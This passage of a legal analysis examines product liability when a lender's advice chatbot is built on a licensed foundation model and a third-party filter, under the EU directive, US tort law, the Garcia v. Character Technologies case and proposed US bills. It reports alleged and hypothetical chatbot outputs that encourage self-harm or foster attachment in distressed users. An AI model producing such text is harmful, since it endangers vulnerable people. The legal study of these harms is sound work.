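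The model provider is in a similar position as long as it runs the model and can change it. A provider that publishes a model for download may be less exposed to liability, since it usually cannot update other firms' copies.

### When a chatbot is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect or that the law requires, regardless of how useful it is or what a particular customer hoped for. Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider, and several of them raise the standard for a money-help chatbot. The court considers how the lender presented the chatbot and the specific needs of its intended users, many of whom will be in debt. It also considers reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Customers in debt will foreseeably write about despair as well as budgets. Warnings alone cannot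 cure a defect, so a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes does not make a defective one safe.

It is less clear whether a single harmful answer is enough to show a defect. The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use as an example of an obvious malfunction, and its maker could not excuse the explosion by pointing to millions of intact bottles. On that analogy, one answer that encourages a customer to self-harm would show a defect. But a chatbot's customers all use the same software, so a court could instead judge the design as a whole. The lender would then argue that it had reduced harmful answers as far as anyone can. The emphasis on liability for unexpected behaviour favours the customer, while the general test, which depends on what the public may expect, gives some support to the lender's argument. No court has yet applied the directive.

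A later customer may also benefit from an earlier customer's case. Under the recitals, a court can find a product defective without examining it if another product in the same production series has already been proven defective. The drafters had in mind products such as life-sustaining medical devices, but the reasoning could extend to a version of a chatbot used by thousands of customers.

### Which losses the directive covers

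The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, which the recitals describe as damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the victim's general state of health and that could require therapy or treatment. A customer therefore has no claim for merely being upset by the chatbot, but may have one for a diagnosed depressive disorder.

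Only natural persons can claim. A sole trader cannot recover for a laptop used exclusively for business, or for lost data used even partly for business. The new rules drop the €500 deductible on property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The directive does not impose liability for pure economic loss, so a customer who loses savings by following wrong advice has no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. These companies will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The article also notes that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the directive would not change that.

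Economic losses do count if they result from a covered injury. The customer with the psychological injury can claim the cost of therapy and wages lost while ill. If the customer who lost savings became clinically depressed as a result, the directive could cover treatment, provided the court accepts that the defect caused the illness. It still would not cover the savings, because the illness did not cause their loss. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

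### The component maker's defence

Under Article 11, the maker of a defective component avoids liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions that product's manufacturer gave it. A model provider may not need this defence, because it can first argue that the model was safe enough for a general-purpose component. If the court agrees, the provider is not liable.

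The defence would work well against some lenders. A lender might write a system prompt that tells the chatbot to keep customers talking and never to mention outside help, or it might let the chatbot delete a customer's files without confirmation. In both cases the danger comes from the product's design. The part of the defence about instructions applies when a provider trains a special version of its model to the lender's specification. A system prompt is probably not an instruction in this sense, since the lender writes it for its own product and nobody at the provider acts on it, but it is certainly part of the design.

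The defence is much less certain when the model writes harmful text in an ordinary conversation and the lender's filter misses it. The provider could argue that a well-designed chatbot would have stopped the text. The word "attributable" could mean that the product's design must be the only cause, the main cause or just one cause of the defect. If one cause were enough, a model provider could escape liability whenever a downstream guardrail failed, and the rule on component makers would hardly ever apply to foundation models. The recitals weigh against that reading because they aim to let injured people claim from both companies. The better reading is that the provider must show that the danger came from the design and not from the model.

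A ban in the provider's terms of use does not by itself remove its liability to an injured customer, because no contract can limit that liability. The ban is only evidence of how the provider presented the model. A provider that sells access to lenders will struggle to show that a chatbot giving help with money was an unforeseeable use.

Any manufacturer can also rely on the development risk defence by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Chatbots are known to sometimes produce false or harmful text, so the defence could only concern a particular, unexpected flaw. Under the recitals, the test also covers knowledge accessible throughout the period of the manufacturer's control. If researchers discover a flaw in 2028, the lender can hardly call it undiscoverable in a chatbot it still runs in 2029.

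### Claiming the whole sum from one company

When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. If the customer's therapy and lost wages come to €40,000 and both the model and the filter were defective, the customer can collect the full amount from the lender, the model provider or the filter's maker. The company that pays can then seek reimbursement from the others, and national law determines each company's share. A company's liability is not reduced when an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. It may be reduced if the injured customer was also at fault, which could apply to someone who deliberately tricked the chatbot into ignoring its restrictions.

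The directive's one exception for small software companies lets a lender waive, by contract, its right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it first marketed the component. The size test includes partner and linked companies, so a start-up owned by a large group may not qualify. The waiver doesn't affect the customer's claim, because the lender is liable for the component either way. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allowed such agreements.

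### Evidence and presumptions

The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which is difficult for someone who has seen only a chat window. Article 9 therefore entitles a customer who has shown that the claim is plausible to relevant evidence that the defendant holds. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. They can protect trade secrets and order the lender to present complex evidence in an understandable form. Under the recitals, disclosure also covers documents that the lender must compile from its existing records.

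The right to evidence applies only against a defendant. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a customer who sues only the lender may never see the model provider's test results. This is one reason to sue both companies from the start.

Article 10 gives the customer several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the customer suffered. Once the customer has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

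The presumption about safety requirements gives the AI Act some effect in private claims, but probably little in lending. Credit scoring is subject to the Act's heavy duties, but it typically harms people through a refused or overpriced loan, which is a pure economic loss. The money-help chatbot can cause psychological injury, but it is subject to few mandatory safety requirements. The presumption will be more useful to patients injured by a high-risk medical device.

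Under the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging is treated as non-compliant and so presumed defective, but the AI Act does not require logging for an ordinary chatbot. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a lender that never kept the conversation may not trigger the presumption for failing to disclose it. The lender would, however, have little evidence to rebut any other presumption.

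The customer can fall back on Article 10(4), which requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the customer faces excessive difficulty in proving the disputed point, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. The customer does not have to explain how an AI system works, or prove the difficulty, to rely on the rule. But the customer still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the recitals say that the rule is meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof, so Hacker and Holweg go too far in calling it a far-reaching reversal of that burden.

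### The injured customer and the four failures

The lender is the manufacturer of the finished chatbot, so it is liable in all four failures if the chatbot was defective and caused a medically recognised injury. The table shows who else may be liable if the lender licensed the model and bought its filter from a separate vendor.

| Failure | What is defective | Who else may be liable | Likely defence |
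|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model writes harmful text and the filter misses it | The chatbot, and probably the model and the filter | Model provider and filter vendor | The model provider may blame the lender's design, with doubtful prospects |
| B: the filter removes a correct warning | The chatbot and probably the filter | Filter vendor | The vendor may show that the lender chose the setting |
| C: a model update makes the old filter ineffective | The chatbot, possibly without a defect in either part | Model provider, if the new version is itself unsafe | The model provider may show that the new version is safe without this filter |
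| D: the lender switches off a built-in safeguard | The chatbot | Probably nobody | The model provider can usually blame the lender's design |

In Failure A, the case against the model provider depends on whether the model itself was unsafe. The harmful conversation is the best evidence that it was, but the provider can reply that every general-purpose model sometimes gives such answers and that the public expects firms to add controls. The customer can answer that the public knows nothing about the controls between the model and the chat window. The court will probably hold both companies liable if the model wrote something seriously harmful in response to an ordinary message.

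A vendor that sells a filter as a separate product faces a demanding test, because Article 7 requires courts to consider any failure of a product meant to prevent damage to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A filter that misses an obvious message about suicide resembles an alarm that stays silent in a fire it did not start. Few people would consider a smoke alarm safe if it missed fires as often as Llama Guard 4 misses harmful answers. But a court would weigh a missed message alongside other circumstances, and it may expect less of software that classifies language than of a device that detects smoke.

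The vendor can also use the component maker's defence by pointing to the lender's choices, if the lender set the threshold too high, applied the filter only to questions, or used a general moderation filter for a danger its categories don't cover. In Failure B, the vendor's position is weaker if the filter removed the warning at its default setting. The model provider played no part in Failure B, since its model gave the right answer, so a lender that wrote its own filter has nobody to share the cost with.

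In Failure C, each part may be safe when tested separately. Article 7 requires the court to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one in question, so the customer could argue that a filter should work with new model versions. That argument is weaker if the lender had tuned the filter to the old model's phrasing. The model provider is not liable merely because its new version answers differently. The lender cannot argue that the defect arose after launch, because it accepted the supply of updates and could have updated its own filter. A careful lender is most likely to pay alone in this failure out of the four.

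In Failure D, the decision to switch off the safeguard is part of the design of the lender's chatbot. The provider could still be liable if it offered the switch to consumer lenders without explaining the danger, because the customer could argue that the model was defective given its instructions and foreseeable use.

### Matching the new provider with the new manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), a firm or person also counts as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. They avoid liability if they prove that the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect.

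If product safety rules set a threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial under the directive's own test if the first risk assessment did not foresee it and it brings a different hazard or a higher risk. This test closely follows the Blue Guide's.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act supplies the threshold for AI. The recitals refer to the General Product Safety Regulation, the EU's law on consumer product safety, but Hacker and Holweg treat the AI Act as the more specific law where the two overlap. The Act's definition would then also determine who becomes a manufacturer under the directive, with a one-to-one mapping between "new provider" and "new manufacturer", subject to the other conditions in Article 8(2). They mainly argue that it would make no sense to use one test for AI inside a consumer product and another for all other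 AI.

A safety layer that lowers risk is a good test of this proposal. Suppose the lender offers its customers a software house's chatbot under the software house's brand and adds its own filter, whose only effect is to stop some harmful answers. The filter is not a substantial modification under the directive's own test, because the hazard is the same and the risk is lower. Under the AI Act's looser wording, though, even an improvement to a high-risk system might count as one.

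Hacker and Holweg avoid this result by reading the AI Act's definition in terms of risk. They would treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces the risks most relevant to the system's purpose, even if it worsens one other risk. Under this test, filters, system prompts and ordinary document retrieval are generally insubstantial changes unless a check reveals a major risk. On their reading, adding the protective filter does not make the firm a new provider or a new manufacturer. The mapping works for a safety layer only because they add a condition of increased risk that Article 3(23) of the AI Act does not contain.

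The mapping is also of little use outside high-risk systems, because an ordinary chatbot has no conformity assessment to compare a change with. The General Product Safety Regulation or the directive's own test must then apply. Both require the change to create a different hazard or increase the risk, so they lead to the same answer for the protective filter.

Article 8(2) is only one of several ways a firm can become a manufacturer. In their summary table, Hacker and Holweg do not count firms as manufacturers if they only write system prompts or add retrieval from ordinary sources. This can be right only for the underlying model. A lender that makes only these changes but offers the chatbot as its own is still the chatbot's manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg also suggest that the original provider is liable if the unmodified model produces the same harmful output. That may be a fair way to divide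 the cost between the companies, but the lender remains liable to the customer for a defective component in its product.

Even the lender that uses the software house's branded chatbot can face strict liability, because it developed the filter for its own use and is therefore the filter's manufacturer. If the filter misses a harmful answer, the customer can argue that a product meant to prevent damage has failed. Without the filter, the lender would probably have faced no strict liability, so a firm can take on liability by adding a guardrail that makes the chatbot safer.

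Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the original manufacturer's control, and modifications that the manufacturer authorises count as within its control. A model provider that sells a fine-tuning service arguably authorises the changes its customers make with it. If so, a customer might become a new provider under the AI Act without becoming a new manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the model provider could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after it released the model.

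### National laws and claims based on fault

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted theirs, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve states had drafts and seven were at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

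The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced in October that the Bundestag had passed the German law. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that consultation on Austria's draft had ended on 12 November, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, customers must rely on the existing national law, which courts have to interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

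Member states may not set stricter or looser rules unless the directive permits it, but their draft laws already differ. Covington counted nine states that keep the development risk defence, while Finland still excludes it. The Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which could help a customer without a diagnosis. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording on the customer's difficulties in proving a claim, and doubts whether the directive allows this. The same chatbot conversation may therefore lead to different results in different countries.

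Customers whose losses the directive does not cover need another ground for their claim, usually contract or fault, under national rules that the directive leaves intact. Because the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, national law still decides how a claimant proves fault. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially hasty and warn that claimants in a long supply chain may find it impossible to prove fault. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring AI liability rules back. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the case for new rules with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament.

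National law may fill part of the gap. Several countries, including Germany under section 823(2) of its Civil Code, allow claims for damages when somebody breaches a statute that protects individuals. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute. If courts agree, the customer who lost savings could sue on this basis if a lender's chatbot had unlawfully exploited customers' financial distress.

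## Product liability in the United States when the model is a component

An American customer of the lender has no single statute like the EU directive to rely on, because product liability in the United States is mostly state law. State courts often borrow their rules from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A section of a Restatement has no force until a court adopts it, and courts do not adopt every section. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) covers component suppliers, so it is the obvious basis for a claim against the model provider.

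### Two routes to the supplier of a component

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised section 5's two routes to liability. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the product's defect caused the harm.

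On the second route, a supplier can be liable even when its component is sound. But it is not liable merely for selling a sound part to a buyer who designs a dangerous product around it. If it were, a valve maker would have to understand every customer's machine and check its design.

The lender offers the finished chatbot under its own name, so it is the obvious defendant if the chatbot counts as a product and is defective. But the customer who lost savings will usually have no strict liability claim against either company, because section 5 covers harm to persons and property, and American courts generally exclude pure economic loss from product liability.

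### What counts as a defect in a general-purpose model

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle from a batch. This category rarely fits software, because every customer uses the same copy. However, a customer could argue that an answer departs from the intended design if it breaks the provider's own content policy.

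Under the Third Restatement, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states ask instead whether the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For a foundation model, the alternative might be more safety training or a rival model of similar price and ability. Suppose the lender's model gives a harmful reply to 40 of 10,000 messages from people in distress, and a comparable model does so for one to four. That difference is much better evidence of a design defect than the single conversation that injured the customer, because any model will sometimes fail.

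The comparison is harder for a general-purpose model, because one that is safe for drafting emails may be unsafe for use with people in debt. As in the EU, the provider can therefore argue that the lender should have added the controls, but this argument is weaker when the model produced the harmful text in reply to an ordinary message.

The third kind of defect is an inadequate warning. If a provider knows its model becomes less reliable in long conversations and does not tell the lender, the lender loses the chance to end or transfer those conversations. Good documentation therefore protects the provider on the first route.

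### The facts alleged in Garcia

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character Technologies ran Character A.I., an app in which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. According to the complaint, Setzer began using the app in April 2023, became addicted within a couple of months, and grew attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it.

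The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had produced evidence. In its order of 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court therefore had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they would support a claim. It let most of the claims proceed, including those for strict liability and negligence, and found that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care.

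The defendants argued that the app was a service and so outside product liability. In an article for lawyers, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the view that software is not a product as the prevailing theory. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case that the order cites, people blamed video games and films for a teenager's killings, and the court distinguished the physical medium, which is a product, from the ideas it carries. Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. A Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product because the injured person's claim, that the app had distracted a driver, concerned how the app worked and not any idea it expressed.

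The judge in *Garcia* applied the same distinction. Some allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave the characters human mannerisms. The court held that Character A.I. was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

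How a customer frames the claim would matter a great deal for the lender. A complaint that the chatbot did not transfer a customer in crisis to staff concerns design, while a complaint that it gave a wrong figure for an exit fee concerns content. Failure A, in which the model writes harmful text and the filter misses it, falls between the two, although the missed message is easier to present as a design fault of the safety layer. The ruling also concerned a finished app, so it is still open whether a model supplied only through a developer interface is itself a product.

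The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. They could have raised the point again later with better arguments.

### Why the claim against Google survived

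Google had neither made nor distributed the app. It argued that the complaint did not identify any Google component in the app or any substantial role for Google in integrating one. The U.S. District Court agreed that Google would not be liable as a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, an earlier Google language model whose underlying technology Google had made public. The court compared this to a failed claim that a drug company was liable as a component supplier because generic drug makers had copied its label.

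Garcia alleged much more involvement by Google. Shazeer and De Freitas, the founders of Character A.I., had developed LaMDA as Google engineers. In 2021 Google refused to let them release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep working on the technology. The complaint suggested that the model behind Character A.I. "was invented and initially built at Google". In 2023 Google supplied the specialised chips and cloud services that ran the model, in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the model and rehired both founders.

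The judge found that these allegations, if true, could make Google a component manufacturer. The component was the intellectual property and AI technology that Google allegedly contributed, and the cloud partnership supported the claim of substantial participation. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which the complaint said had led the boy to read too much into its text. This reasoning mostly follows the second route, because the order treats integrating the model into the app as what made the app defective. The judge did not decide whether the model was defective on its own.

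A claim against Google for aiding and abetting also survived. It required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and the court thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support that element. It also required substantial assistance, and the judge stressed that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs and offered them only to highly sophisticated customers.

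Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says the ruling means that courts could pull the entire AI supply chain into such cases, including cloud companies and foundation model developers. This is probably right about whom claimants will sue, and a defendant that fails to get a case dismissed early faces expensive disclosure and pressure to settle. But as a statement of the law it goes further than the ruling does, because a company that sells the same access to its model, on the same terms, to thousands of firms has few of the ties that Garcia alleged.

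The court never decided whether the allegations were true. In July 2025 it refused to certify the order for an early appeal, as the National Law Review notes, so no higher court reviewed the order. The parties settled in January 2026. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had settled four other cases. The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

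Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. A component supplier may therefore be the only defendant able to pay new claims over the app.

### When help with integration becomes participation

Ordinary support from a model provider probably does not amount to substantial participation. Under the Restatement's official comments on section 5, technical services or advice about a component are not enough by themselves. The *Garcia* order cites a case in which a court found no substantial participation even though the supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The order quotes that court's observation that most components "are designed to operate within an assembled final product". General documentation, sample code and a help desk involve a provider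 less than joint design does.

A hosted filter is also a component, as it is under the EU directive. If the lender rents one from its model provider, the customer can argue on the first route that the filter itself was defective. The second route depends on who chose the filter's threshold. The provider has a good defense if the lender chose it, but if the provider's engineers chose it for the lender, they took part in the design.

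The same reasoning applies when the provider helps with the rest of the product. A provider whose staff write the lender's system prompt and decide when the chatbot transfers a customer to a person is no longer just a supplier of parts. If those decisions make the chatbot dangerous, the provider can be liable even though its model was sound. This could apply to Failure D if the provider's staff recommended switching off the safeguard. Otherwise, the provider's only likely exposure is for a poor warning about the switch.

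*Garcia* leaves some doubt about whether hosting a model counts as participation. The judge treated access to Google's cloud as evidence of participation because the app could not have existed without it. Taken literally, this reasoning would cover every company that runs a model on its own servers for others, since its customers' products could not exist without those servers. Later courts will probably limit the reasoning to tailored services, which is how the same order distinguished Google's services when it discussed aiding and abetting.

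### The suits that followed

By early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on a claim against both a model provider and an independent firm that built on its model. The closest case is a class action against xAI, the company behind the Grok models, filed in a federal court in California on 16 March 2026 and described in Quartz's *Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI*. The teenagers claim that somebody made sexual images of them with another company's app, which ran on Grok under licence. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, accuses xAI of profiting from such licences while refusing to adopt the industry's standard preventive measures. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how far a model provider can rely on its licensee to install guardrails.

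Most other suits concern a company's own chatbot. A California court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Those cases could establish what counts as a defect in a model, but not when a supplier has participated in another company's design. In May 2026, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, as Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reported.

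### Two proposed statutes

Legislators could settle many of these questions. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. This model bill covers only highly capable general-purpose models that could cause death, severe psychological harm or comparable damage if they ran without meaningful human control. Both bills use "deployer" more broadly than the EU AI Act does, so the term includes an integrating firm such as the lender.

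| Question | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute model bill |
|---|---|---|
| When does the downstream firm take the developer's place? | After a substantial modification or intentional misuse, or when nobody can make the developer answer for the harm | After a substantial alteration that proximately caused the harm |
| Does ordinary prompting count? | No, if the developer authorised, intended or reasonably anticipated it | No, by express exclusion |
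| Does ordinary filtering count? | No, for the same reason; a further exception covers changes that solely reduce a new or additional risk | Probably not, though the bill does not name filters |
| Who must prove a defect? | The customer | The customer, under state law |
| Who must prove the modification? | No express rule | The developer |
| How do the firms share the loss? | Each pays for the portion its conduct caused, read literally | The customer can collect the whole sum from any liable firm, which can then claim contribution |
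| Does it cover lost savings? | Yes, as financial injury | State law decides |

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer's change is a substantial modification only if it alters the product's purpose, function, design or use, and if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it when the product left its control. A system prompt that limits the chatbot to budgeting meets neither condition in practice, because providers sell their models for this kind of customisation.

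The exception for risk reduction covers only a modification that "solely" reduces a risk, so it may not protect the filter in Failure B, which removes a correct warning and creates a new danger. Its protection would then depend on the rule about anticipated changes. It is also unclear whether a "new or additional" risk, as the exception puts it, includes the harmful answers that the model produced from the start.

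A larger problem is that the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns" an AI system. The lender is a deployer of the model, but it also designed the chatbot, an application that itself meets the definition of an AI system. A court could treat the lender as the chatbot's developer, with full liability from the start, and the rules on modification would then hardly matter to it. Another clause protects a deployer that licenses a product from liability based solely on owning or using it, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of firms that use a finished system. The bill needs a rule for products that contain other AI products.

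The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids this problem by treating the foundation model as the product. The developer remains its manufacturer unless someone else materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that change caused the harm. The bill does not count prompting, retrieval from documents, routine fine-tuning or any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable as such a change. This last exclusion is broad for a provider that publishes its model for download, because people have been removing the safety training from such models for years.

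#### Proving the case

Under both bills, the customer must prove a defect. The AI LEAD Act allows claims on four grounds: careless design, careless warnings, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. In design claims, the customer must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. The text attaches this requirement to the careless design ground, so it is unclear whether it also applies to strict liability. Courts may infer a defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and other causes do not fully explain it. Breaching a safety statute counts as a defect, but compliance is only evidence against one.

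The model bill helps the customer more. It treats a model's harmful output as the product of the model, whether or not anyone foresaw the output. This would remove the distinction between design and content that the judge drew in *Garcia*. Courts would consider whether people could control the model, how robust its refusals and filters were, and how well the developer had tested it. Developers would have to keep the relevant records for at least six years, and courts could infer facts against a developer whose records were missing.

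#### Sharing the loss

Suppose a customer's therapy and lost wages come to $40,000 and a court finds the model provider 70% responsible and the lender 30%. The AI LEAD Act provides that each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. The phrase contradicts itself, because joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole. Under a literal reading, the provider owes $28,000 and the lender $12,000, and the customer bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the words about portions, which suggests that the sponsors may have meant the usual rule.

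Under the model bill, the customer could collect all $40,000 from the lender, which could then recover $28,000 from the provider. To divide the loss, the court would consider how much each firm contributed to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. The two bills also void certain liability waivers between the firms, and the model bill voids indemnities that favour the developer.

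The bills also differ on what happens when a company cannot pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the AI LEAD Act would make the deployer liable to the same extent, with a right to recover the money from the developer if it can. A lender that builds on a model from a small or foreign company could therefore take on that company's liability. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make claims against them easier. It has no matching rule for an insolvent deployer, which was the more pressing problem once Character.AI had failed.

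### Failures A and D under the two bills

Suppose the harmful text that the filter misses in Failure A causes a psychological injury. Under the AI LEAD Act, the model provider is liable if the customer proves the model was defective. The lender has not substantially modified the model, because the provider expected it to write prompts and add a filter. If the court treats the lender only as a deployer and the provider is solvent and a party to the case, the court must dismiss the lender on request. The poor filter does not prevent dismissal, because missing a harmful answer is neither a modification nor an intentional misuse. The customer might still sue the lender for negligence under state law, since the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict. If the court treats the lender as the developer of the chatbot, the lender must defend the chatbot's design like any other manufacturer.

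The Future of Life Institute model bill would apply to both companies in Failure A. The provider is the model's manufacturer and could hardly prove that an ordinary filter had altered the model. If the court found the model defective, the lender would also be liable to the extent that its filter's failure was a proximate cause of the injury. If the court found the model safe, the customer would have no claim against the lender under the bill, but ordinary state claims would remain.

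In Failure D, the provider authorised the lender's change by offering a switch for the safeguard, so the change is probably not a substantial modification under the AI LEAD Act. As a mere deployer, the lender could again leave the case, although it made the decision that caused the harm. If the provider's terms allowed customers to use the switch only for medical research, for example, the lender's change would be unauthorised. If the provider also could not reasonably have anticipated the change, the lender would be liable as a developer. The provider would still escape strict liability only for harm that the modification "solely" caused. Providers would have a good reason to write narrow conditions for every setting.

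Under the model bill, the provider also remains the manufacturer in Failure D, because its documentation anticipated the setting and it knew that customers would use it. However, the court would give heavy weight to the lender's decision when dividing the loss. The EU directive, by contrast, usually leaves the lender to pay the whole loss.

The definition of harm also matters in Failure D. If the safeguard had been designed to block risky investment tips, a customer who lost savings could claim under the AI LEAD Act, which, unlike the EU directive, counts financial injury as harm.

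### Bills in Congress and shields for developers

The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. Three more senators, including the Republican Marsha Blackburn, joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *S2937*. At the start of August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced.

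The main federal proposal in the other direction, Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (S. 2081), would give developers immunity from civil claims if they met certain conditions. Lummis designed it for AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work, so a chatbot for a lender's customers would probably fall outside it. Steptoe also listed this bill as only introduced.

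Other proposals would limit state law without explicitly granting developers immunity. A House discussion draft from June 2026 included a clause overriding state and local AI laws (Brooks Pierce, *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would also override state AI laws but would impose a federal duty of care on developers (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That duty concerns "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026), so it would do little for one injured borrower. An override's effect on the lender's customer would depend on whether it covered ordinary injury claims or only statutes about AI.

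Texas already has a narrow liability shield. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company is not liable to the state merely because someone else used its AI system in a way the act prohibits. Individuals cannot sue under the act, so the shield does not protect a provider from a customer's product liability claim.

After the AI hacking incidents of 2026, several members of Congress proposed expanding liability for AI harms. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Under Hawley's plan, AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). A House Democrat also circulated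 a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Objections to strict liability for general-purpose tools

Opponents of strict liability for model providers can argue, following the logic of section 5, that a company whose model serves law firms, schools and lenders cannot foresee what each will do with it, and that strict liability would make it the insurer of other firms' products. The Future of Life Institute replies in its findings that frontier developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. Strict liability also would not cover every injury, because a customer must prove a defect. The institute's reply is more persuasive for text that would be harmful in any product, and less so where an answer was dangerous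 only because of a lender's own loan terms, which the model provider never saw.

Google's argument about changing outputs points to a second difficulty. No two conversations are the same, so a court cannot compare one bad answer with a blueprint. Courts can instead compare error rates across many conversations, as in the example of the 10,000 messages, but this requires access to the model and expert witnesses, which few individual customers can afford. Liability for outputs also raises the constitutional question that *Garcia* left open. The AI LEAD Act's findings state that it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech", but its text has no rule separating design from content. The model bill expressly attaches liability to outputs, so it is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

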